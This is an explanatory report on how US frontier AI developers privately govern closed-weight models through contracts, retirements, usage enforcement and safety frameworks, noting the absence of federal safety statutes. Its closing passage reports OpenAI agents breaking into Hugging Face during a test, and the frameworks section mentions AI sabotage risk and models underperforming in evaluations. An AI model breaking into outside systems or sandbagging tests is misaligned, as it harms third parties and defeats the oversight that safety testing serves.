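# Private governance of closed-weight frontier AI models and the gaps in US statutory oversight

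## What a closed model is and who controls it

A closed-weight AI model is one whose developer keeps the trained model on its own servers, or on those of its cloud partners, and sells access to it as a service. Many of the best-known American models are offered this way, including Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), but they never receive the model itself. The developer therefore decides what to train, who may use the model, for what purposes and for how long. This is private governance, in which companies make and enforce the rules through contracts, internal policies and boards, without a public authority. In early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal statute setting safety duties for those decisions.

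The worry is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. American lawmakers often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill.

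### Why the weights matter

During training, software repeatedly shows the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. When training stops, the weights are stored in files, and for practical purposes those files are the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run it. They can also train it further, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

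A developer that holds the only copies of a model can change the product for everybody at once. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of what it has switched off or soon will, gives a small example. Customers used to be able to set temperature, a parameter that controls how random a model's answers are. Anthropic removed it and two related settings from the API version of 21 October 2026, and a request under that version that includes any of them returns an error.

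The developer also sees how people use the model. Anthropic explains in *Covered Models* that some misuse shows up only across many requests, so it retains usage data for a period and checks it as a whole for models that it thinks need extra safeguards. The developer can turn a model off, too. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching them. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, the US government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards and directed Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic said that checking nationality in real time was difficult, and suspended access for everyone.

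None of this works on open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. The copies run on other people's machines, so the developer sees no requests and cannot force an update. It can take down the download link and sue anyone it finds breaking the licence, but it cannot recall the files. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer cannot remove it from existing copies.

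Anthropic acknowledges several drawbacks of closed weights. When it retires a model, users who valued it have to switch to another, and researchers lose the system they were studying. A researcher with her own copy of an open model can keep studying it. The safety argument for keeping weights closed also depends on nobody stealing them. A thief who copies the files has roughly what an open release would have given him, so the FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to weights among the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report.

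### From training to retirement

Anthropic decided which data to train its Mythos models on, how much computing power to use, and when to stop training. No federal statute required the company to ask anyone's permission.

A developer can use a finished model inside the company before anyone outside has access to it, a practice called internal deployment. Staff may use the model to write code or help build its successor, and customer contracts don't apply because there are no customers yet. The practice matters more as models improve. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that frontier models now write their own internal code, and advocates of regulation complain that the systems do more of the work on their own while their reasoning becomes harder to follow. The developer also decides whether to use a model internally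 and what precautions to take.

Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a disruptive model. Less than three months later, it was selling a public version, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). No outside body had to certify before that release that the safeguards had become sufficient.

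Anthropic put the model on general sale on 9 June 2026 and split it into two products. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, both have the same capabilities, specifications and price. Fable 5, the version on general sale, comes with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. Mythos 5 comes without them and goes to approved partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic decides who gets the version without classifiers. It kept the same division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI also staged a release that summer, opening GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview on 26 June with general availability planned for later (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

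The June shutdown is the decision in this history that someone outside the company plainly forced. More than 100 approved American organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted its restrictions four days later, although according to Slaughter and May, limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

Anthropic marked Mythos Preview "deprecated" on the day its successor appeared, meaning that the model still works but the company no longer recommends it. Anthropic has not announced a retirement date for it. The company has already retired an older model, Claude Opus 4, giving notice on 14 April 2026 and retiring it on 15 June, after which requests to it failed. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. It gave users of Opus 4.5 exactly 60 days, telling them on 23 November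 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027.

OpenAI's stated policy gives longer notice. *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but OpenAI may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. A developer can also retire a model from one service while keeping it in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but continued to offer it through the API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Amazon sets its own retirement dates on its cloud platform, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages itself, so these business partners share the decision with the developer.

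When Anthropic retires a model, customers lose access to it. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to offer the models again some day.

### Five kinds of rule

Several kinds of rules affect these decisions. They differ considerably in how easily someone can change them and in who can act on a breach, though news coverage tends not to distinguish between them.

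| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer and its customer | The parties, in whatever way the contract allows | Either party, in court if necessary |
| Company policy | The developer | The developer | The developer; outsiders only where a contract or a law makes the policy binding |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | Any company that decides to leave | Usually nobody in court; customers, the press and officials can apply pressure |
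| Executive order | The president | The same president or a later one | The president, over federal agencies; agencies over companies only where a statute already gives them the power |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | The legislature, by passing another law | Agencies, prosecutors and courts, and sometimes private plaintiffs |

Company policy can become binding through contract or law. A usage policy, the developer's list of what customers may not do, starts as company policy and binds customers because the contract incorporates it. A safety framework, in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require, also started as company policy, but California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Anthropic's category of "Covered Models" is still only company policy, because Anthropic invented it,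 decides which models belong in it, and could drop it.

The obvious example of a voluntary commitment is the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. A company that dismissed its auditors would embarrass itself and might annoy the White House, but the accord alone would not allow any regulator to penalize it.

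An executive order can impose legal duties on AI developers, but a later president can revoke it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring companies building certain powerful models to report to the government on how they trained and tested them. The order could bind developers because it drew on the Defense Production Act, an existing statute that gives the president certain powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty less than fifteen months after it began. If Congress had written the same duty into a statute, ending it would have taken another act of Congress.

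Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when the two conflict or when Congress decides that states should stay out of a subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how Trahan changed the FRONTIER Act's ceiling from July into a floor in November.

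### What "no comprehensive federal statute" means

Congress has passed laws on AI, but the duties in them fall mostly on the government. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress began in 2017, and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills. Arguably the most expansive was the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a federal office to support AI work across the government, a committee to coordinate the agencies and another to advise them. It also directed science agencies to support AI research. Other acts deal with how agencies themselves buy and use AI.

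Some federal laws do regulate specific harms by private actors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists it as the first federal statute aimed specifically at AI-generated content. The act regulates publication and doesn't restrict which models a developer can train. AI companies are also subject to general laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to them as it does to other companies, and the June directive to Anthropic was an export control measure.

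No federal act requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, report the results or any accident, get approval before training or release, or accept inspection simply because it is developing a frontier model. An agency may well demand documents, but only when it is investigating a suspected breach of some more general law. The government can also examine models before release if developers agree. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides a 30-day window for agencies to examine the most advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Cravath lawyers point out that the scheme is voluntary and that the order contains no mandatory preclearance.

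Any such statement needs a date, since Congress is working on the subject. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2025 that no federal law established broad regulatory authority over AI. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, by Colorado Legislative Council Staff, found that executive orders still mainly defined national policy. In November, Tam's *United States*, an overview by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reported that congressional proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment had not become law. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* still described an "absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Two days later, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. Its list of leading proposals included safety standards, independent evaluation and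 compulsory incident reporting, which suggests that federal law did not already impose these requirements on developers.

The annual defence bill could still make this claim false before the new Congress meets in January 2027, since such bills have often included AI provisions. But the additions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern exports of AI chips. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also identifies chip exports as the AI issue on which the outgoing Congress might act. Legislation on chip exports would not give developers new safety duties for their models.

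People disagree about whether the lack of a broad federal AI law is a problem. Supporters of such a law argue that it would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and raise public trust. Opponents reply that the industry is already taking steps to regulate itself, and that more rules would slow American companies at a time of intense international competition. The opponents' case depends largely on whether self-regulation works, which can be partly checked by looking at what the companies' rules require and what has happened when following them was expensive.

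### Who can see, stop and penalise

Under any of these rules, the power to see what a developer does, the power to stop it and the power to penalise it afterwards often belong to different people. In June 2026 the US government interrupted the sale of Fable 5, although no statute had entitled it to watch Anthropic train the model. Customers see the answers they pay for and can sue over a broken contract, but they cannot see or influence internal deployment. An engineer at the company might see nearly everything but have no authority to halt a release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give these powers to separate bodies. Licensed private assessors would get access to the largest developers' unredacted records, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal and state attorneys general could seek fines.

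## How access is sold, limited and withdrawn

A customer in a dispute with an AI developer has little to rely on except the contract, which the developer usually wrote. OpenAI's contracts are a useful example because it sells its models through all the common channels. People can subscribe to ChatGPT, businesses can pay for the API or sign an enterprise contract, cloud companies resell access, and a few vetted organisations can get capabilities that OpenAI withholds from everyone else.

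### What the buyer gets

ChatGPT subscribers get an app and whatever models OpenAI chooses to put in it. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, they keep their rights in what they type and own the answers they receive, though another user may receive and own much the same answer. OpenAI keeps all rights in the service and may train its models on subscribers' conversations unless they opt out.

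Businesses that connect their software through the API pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens sent to GPT-6.2 Sol and $10 per million tokens it returned, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Businesses can build the model into products they sell. A mid-2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, granted customers a "non-exclusive right to access and use" its services, including for this purpose. Some customers also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. The new weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so customers keep their examples but cannot take the resulting model to another supplier.

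Companies can also buy accounts for their staff. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists a single OpenAI agreement, effective from 1 January 2026, that covers both the API and the business versions of ChatGPT. An employee's access then depends on her employer as well as OpenAI, because the company's administrator can read her conversations and remove her access. If an employee signed up on her own with a work email address, OpenAI may move her account into her employer's, usually after notifying her.

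OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure that they follow its terms and that the arrangement is safe at scale. Such a contract can include clauses that the standard terms lack, such as a right for OpenAI to cancel if someone buys the partner.

Customers can also use OpenAI's models through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. They then depend on two companies, because the cloud provider runs the service and OpenAI still decides which models to supply.

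### Choosing who gets the dangerous version

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public, but only approved partners can buy Mythos 5, the same model without the safety classifiers. Software companies often sell a better version to anyone who will pay more, but an organisation that Anthropic turns down cannot get Mythos 5 at any price.

Anthropic has a reason to screen customers as well as requests. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to find a weakness in the same software, and a classifier given only the request cannot tell them apart. If it blocks both, the hospital loses a chance to find the weakness before the gang does. Vetting customers gives the developer some information about their purpose that the request does not contain.

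OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it said it planned to widen access and offer less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, while the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests.

Vetting probably favours big organisations, since developers can check them quickly. An independent security researcher may be just as honest but have much less evidence to prove it. As of early December 2026, no federal AI statute governed how developers chose among applicants or gave rejected applicants a right to reasons or an appeal. Approved users can also lose access, as Anthropic's partners did in June when a government order led the company to suspend Mythos 5.

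### What OpenAI promises and what it reserves

OpenAI can change its consumer terms at any time. It promises at least 30 days' notice of a change that materially harms users, and any other change takes effect when OpenAI posts it on its website. A user who disagrees has to stop using the service. Subscription price rises also come with 30 days' notice and apply from the next renewal, so a subscriber can cancel first. As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI had not changed its consumer terms by the autumn. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026) shows the same text on 21 October as earlier that month.

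OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The last ground is very wide because it requires no breach, only a possible harm, and OpenAI decides whether it applies. The terms set no notice period for any of these cases, though OpenAI does give advance notice before closing a free account that has been inactive for more than a year.

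Payments to OpenAI are non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it promises advance notice and a refund of any unused prepayment, but it makes no such promise to a subscriber whose account it closes. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow it to suspend or terminate prepaid credits along with the customer's account. It can also cancel credits without a refund if the holder tries to sell them or give them away.

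Under OpenAI's terms, users may not reverse engineer its models, except where the law protects their right to do so. They also may not extract answers automatically or use them to develop competing models. These bans are aimed at distillation, in which someone collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate them. A competitor without access to the weights can still learn a good deal this way. Users own the answers they receive but may not train competing models on them, while OpenAI may train on users' conversations unless they opt out.

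OpenAI caps its liability for service failures and damage at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. A user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. OpenAI also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, so a freelancer who could not work for a week would have no claim to the missed income. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and some states forbid parts of them.

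A user with a complaint must first try to settle it informally. If it isn't settled within 60 days, she can start arbitration, a private procedure in which a lawyer or retired judge, rather than a court, decides the case. She can opt out of arbitration, but only within 30 days of opening the account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Otherwise she gives up her rights to a jury trial and to join a class action, even for disputes that arose before the terms existed. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups the claims in batches of up to 50.

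Either side may use small claims court, and either may go straight to court to stop unauthorised use of the service or infringement of intellectual property. OpenAI is much more likely to need the second exception, since a customer who wants her account back will usually have to arbitrate.

SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sends disputes with American consumers to court in one of two Texas counties and keeps arbitration as a fallback. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, also require users to waive class actions as far as the law allows.

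OpenAI indemnifies its business customers, but not consumers, against third-party claims that its services infringe intellectual property. The table compares the consumer terms with the business agreement as described in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which is an outside site's summary and can't replace the contract.

| | Consumer terms | Business agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | None unless the law requires it, except for unused prepaid services that OpenAI discontinues | Fees are non-refundable, and customers cannot cancel minimum commitments unless the law requires it |
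| Grounds for suspension | Breach, legal requirement, possible risk or harm | Breach, legal requirement, need to prevent harm |
| Limit on OpenAI's liability | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Tied to twelve months' spending |
| Intellectual property claims by others | No indemnity from OpenAI; organisations using these terms indemnify OpenAI | OpenAI indemnifies the customer, with exceptions |
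| Disputes | Individual arbitration, with a 30-day chance to opt out | Binding arbitration, including for disputes that arose before signing |

The indemnity has exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for example, it doesn't cover infringing output that came from a third party's content. On suspension, refunds and damages, a company that has built its business on the API seems to be in roughly the same position as a casual ChatGPT user, although it has far more to lose.

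Most customers accept these clauses unread, but publicity can change them. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published terms for its Business Hub, which tells companies how their websites appear in ChatGPT. Lawyers thought publishers who signed up could lose the right to bring certain claims against OpenAI, including over articles they had published before joining. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November, hours after Digiday first contacted it.

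OpenAI said that it had never intended the old wording to cover such cases. Gary Kibel, a lawyer who advises media companies, called it "incredibly intentional". The new version limits the waiver to claims arising from a company's own chatbot on the service. Publishers got this correction because somebody read the contract in its first week and a reporter asked about it. Another lawyer told Digiday that businesses can sue for money but still give up the right to seek a court order stopping OpenAI from using certain customer data.

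### Enforcing a usage policy

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, replacing one from October 2025. OpenAI monitors how people use its services, and anyone who breaks its rules or gets around its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties.

No company has enough staff to read every request, so the first check is usually automatic. A classifier scores each request or answer for signs of misuse, such as malicious software, and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it flags something. In a hypothetical example, one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would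 be mistakes.

A developer that banned people after a single flag would therefore ban many innocent customers. It can instead refuse only the flagged request, or pass it to a weaker model that is less useful to an attacker. Switching models lets an innocent user keep working, but she gets a worse answer than she paid for and may not know why.

The usage data Anthropic retains for its Covered Models can reveal misuse, but keeping conversations also lets people read them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy. Even if the allegations prove false, more monitoring for safety generally means less privacy for everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing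 wrong.

Banning an account does little if its owner can open another. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration and forbids users to share accounts, but a determined person can lie. Checking documents would make evasion harder but would require collecting more personal data. In June, Anthropic had difficulty establishing its users' nationality, which suggests that developers may know little about who their customers are.

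A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI suspended her by mistake can appeal to its support team, so the company that made the decision also reviews it. OpenAI does not promise to give reasons or to answer by a set date.

### A small firm that depends on one model

A hypothetical four-person company sells software that summarises letters for insurance brokers. The software is built on GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each month the company sends the model a billion tokens and gets 100 million back. At $0.25 per million tokens sent and $2 per million received, its monthly bill is $450.

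On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini in the API on 11 December, together with GPT-5, o3 and several related models. After that date, requests to these models return an error. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would raise the firm's bill to $1,500 at the same volume. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, would cut it to $150, and TecAdmin suggests testing it first for work of this kind. The firm has to check whether the summaries are still good enough, and may have to change its code, since the new models reject one of the settings that GPT-5 accepted. If the firm had fine-tuned GPT-5 mini on its own letters, the fine-tuned version would stop working on the same day and the firm would have to start again.

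The firm probably can't claim anything for this. OpenAI gave the six months' notice that its policy provides for generally available models. Under the mid-2025 agreement, a customer could end its contract if an update materially reduced what the service could do. It had five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, and then had to give 30 days' notice of its own. Ending the contract wouldn't have covered the firm's cost of rebuilding the product.

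Google handles some retirements by redirecting requests to newer models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that this applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 December 2026. The customer's software keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost change. For a firm that summarises insurance letters, this could be worse than an error message, because months might pass before a broker notices that the summaries have begun leaving out exclusions. Anthropic publishes "not sooner than" retirement dates for some models it has not yet decided to retire, which gives customers a little more time to plan.

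Suspension is more dangerous for the firm because it can come without warning. Some of the firm's letters concern arson and poisoning, and a classifier might wrongly flag a batch of them as planning for a crime. A broker might also misuse the software. If OpenAI concludes that it must cut the firm off to prevent harm, the firm's product stops working that day, and the brokers may have claims against the firm under their own contracts.

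The firm can ask OpenAI to reconsider and, if that fails, go to arbitration. Suppose it wins and proves that the mistake cost it $200,000 in lost customers. A cap of twelve months' spending, or $5,400 at $450 a month, would limit its recovery to less than 3% of its loss. Few lawyers would take the case for a share of $5,400.

Third, OpenAI could start selling its own tool for summarising insurance letters. OpenAI forbids consumers to use its answers to build competing models, but its consumer terms contain no promise to stay out of its users' markets, and few suppliers would put one in a standard contract. American courts generally let a company choose whom it deals with, and the exceptions in antitrust law are narrow. The firm would then compete with the company that makes the model they both use and sets the price the firm pays for it.

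It can protect itself by writing software that works with several suppliers' models and keeping a set of test letters to compare them. It could also run an open model on its own server. TecAdmin points out that nobody can retire such a model, but running one means paying for the hardware and accepting whatever quality the model provides. For four people with a $450 monthly bill, any of these precautions may not seem worth the expense until they need it.

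### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, was a much bigger customer and had its own contract. Its users could choose among models from different companies. In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

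On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said this 76-day notice was the longest the contract provided. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes that Cursor could have chosen an earlier date. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep the existing models but would not get new ones such as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

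OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its experience with companies controlled by Elon Musk. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control, as Shah and Kalia also reported for Reuters, so it did not need to prove any wrongdoing.

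Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers who wanted those models could use them inside Cursor through their own API accounts, or go through Azure or Bedrock. This would not have restored several of Cursor's most convenient features, which depend on access that Cursor itself arranges, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026).

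The workaround makes OpenAI's reasoning harder to judge. OpenAI may have feared that SpaceX would collect its models' answers and train Grok on them, but with the workaround the same answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned. OpenAI could reply that it would then have had a direct contract with each programmer and could have cut off anyone who abused it. But it also had a commercial motive, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI may well have both distrusted SpaceX and wanted to weaken a rival, and the contract did not require anyone to establish which mattered more.

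When the deadline arrived on 12 November, OpenAI extended it and kept the models available. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, and the editor now offered the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had refused to supply in August.

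OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their answers, and that technical progress by the two teams had made the agreement possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The announcement also didn't explain how the protections work, so outsiders can't tell whether they address the danger OpenAI described in August or whether the two sides mainly agreed on a price.

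Cursor's users never lost access to the older models, but Cursor had a $60 billion owner and many other models to offer while it negotiated. The firm with the insurance letters has neither, and if OpenAI cut it off, OpenAI would seem to have little reason to offer it a new deal.

### Should a developer be able to take access back?

A developer that discovers someone using its model to break into computers can stop them within minutes by revoking their access, whereas it could otherwise only sue or call the police while the attacks continued. OpenAI can also enforce its ban on distillation by closing an account that is harvesting answers, without first winning a lawsuit. A developer can also repair a faulty model for every customer at once.

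The drawback for customers is that they become dependent on the supplier. After the Cursor announcement, Popular AI advised programmers that they do not really control their own work if their prompts, tools and tests work with only one supplier. The insurance software is dependent in the same way, and perhaps so are the brokers who rely on it without knowing which model it uses. A developer can also exclude someone for a bad reason or by mistake, and that person may have no practical way to get an independent opinion.

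The main argument for letting developers revoke access is speed. A developer that thinks an attack is under way shouldn't have to wait for a hearing. That is a good argument for letting it act first, but not for exempting the decision from independent review the following week. Many revocations aren't urgent anyway. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice and GPT-5 users six months, which is long enough for an outsider to hear a complaint.

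Developers could reasonably object that giving reasons helps abusers, since somebody who learns which requests were flagged can avoid them next time, and that thousands of fraudulent appeals would take up a reviewer's time. To address these problems, the reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and charge a small fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds. Banks face a similar difficulty when they close accounts on suspicion of fraud, yet in Britain an independent ombudsman can still examine a customer's complaint.

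## How companies decide what to train and release

A contract matters only after a developer has decided to train a model and sell it. The largest developers have written safety frameworks to guide those earlier decisions. Each company can rewrite its own framework, which raises the question of whether one has ever made a company do something expensive that it would rather have avoided. Some evidence on this has been available since 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had reached a warning level set in their frameworks.

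### From a named risk to a decision

Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons are a fairly typical example. The company first identifies the risk that somebody will use a model to make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, then sets a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

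Next, the company tests the model. Testers might ask it questions that a weapon-maker would need answered, or compare how well novices plan to make a weapon with and without its help. The testers have to get the model's best performance, because a model that refuses or answers carelessly can look less capable than it is.

If the model may have crossed the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic's list for this threshold includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and precautions against theft of the weights. The company then has to judge how much risk remains. A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts would still let through about ten of a thousand, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those ten answers contain.

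Once a risk assessment is complete at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.

All these steps leave room for judgement. "Significantly help" has no numerical definition, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model does it. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. Since October 2024, its staff have instead had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The reason is sensible, but the change means that the people making the argument also choose the evidence for it.

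### How the frameworks differ

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help novices make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts able to design new ones. The third covers models that people trust with important work and that could sabotage it. The fourth covers models that automate research, including AI research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but it has still restricted Mythos.

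The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

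Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
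| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | A safety case before release |
| Training and internal use | Risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | Safeguards required from Critical | Safety case also for large internal deployments at some AI research levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Google's internal governance bodies |
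| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Google |

Rules are weakest for internal deployment. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model during that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, but Anthropic's own staff run the models, assess them and write the report.

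Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in setting numerical limits. For example, xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This limit is much easier to check than a phrase like "significantly help", but it still allows a model to lie nearly half the time on the test.

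In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not said how much risk they would accept, or which capabilities would make them pause development.

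The study came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its scores are somewhat out of date. It also graded only what companies had written, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better framework even if it then ignored it. A company that paused training for a month without having promised to would get no credit.

Companies can also drop a risk from their frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. No outsider had to approve the change. Whether or not OpenAI was right to make it, a model's dangerous skill at manipulation would no longer put it over any of the framework's thresholds.

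### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI published this version of the framework, one critic called the threshold "extremely high" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

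During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case what could resume.

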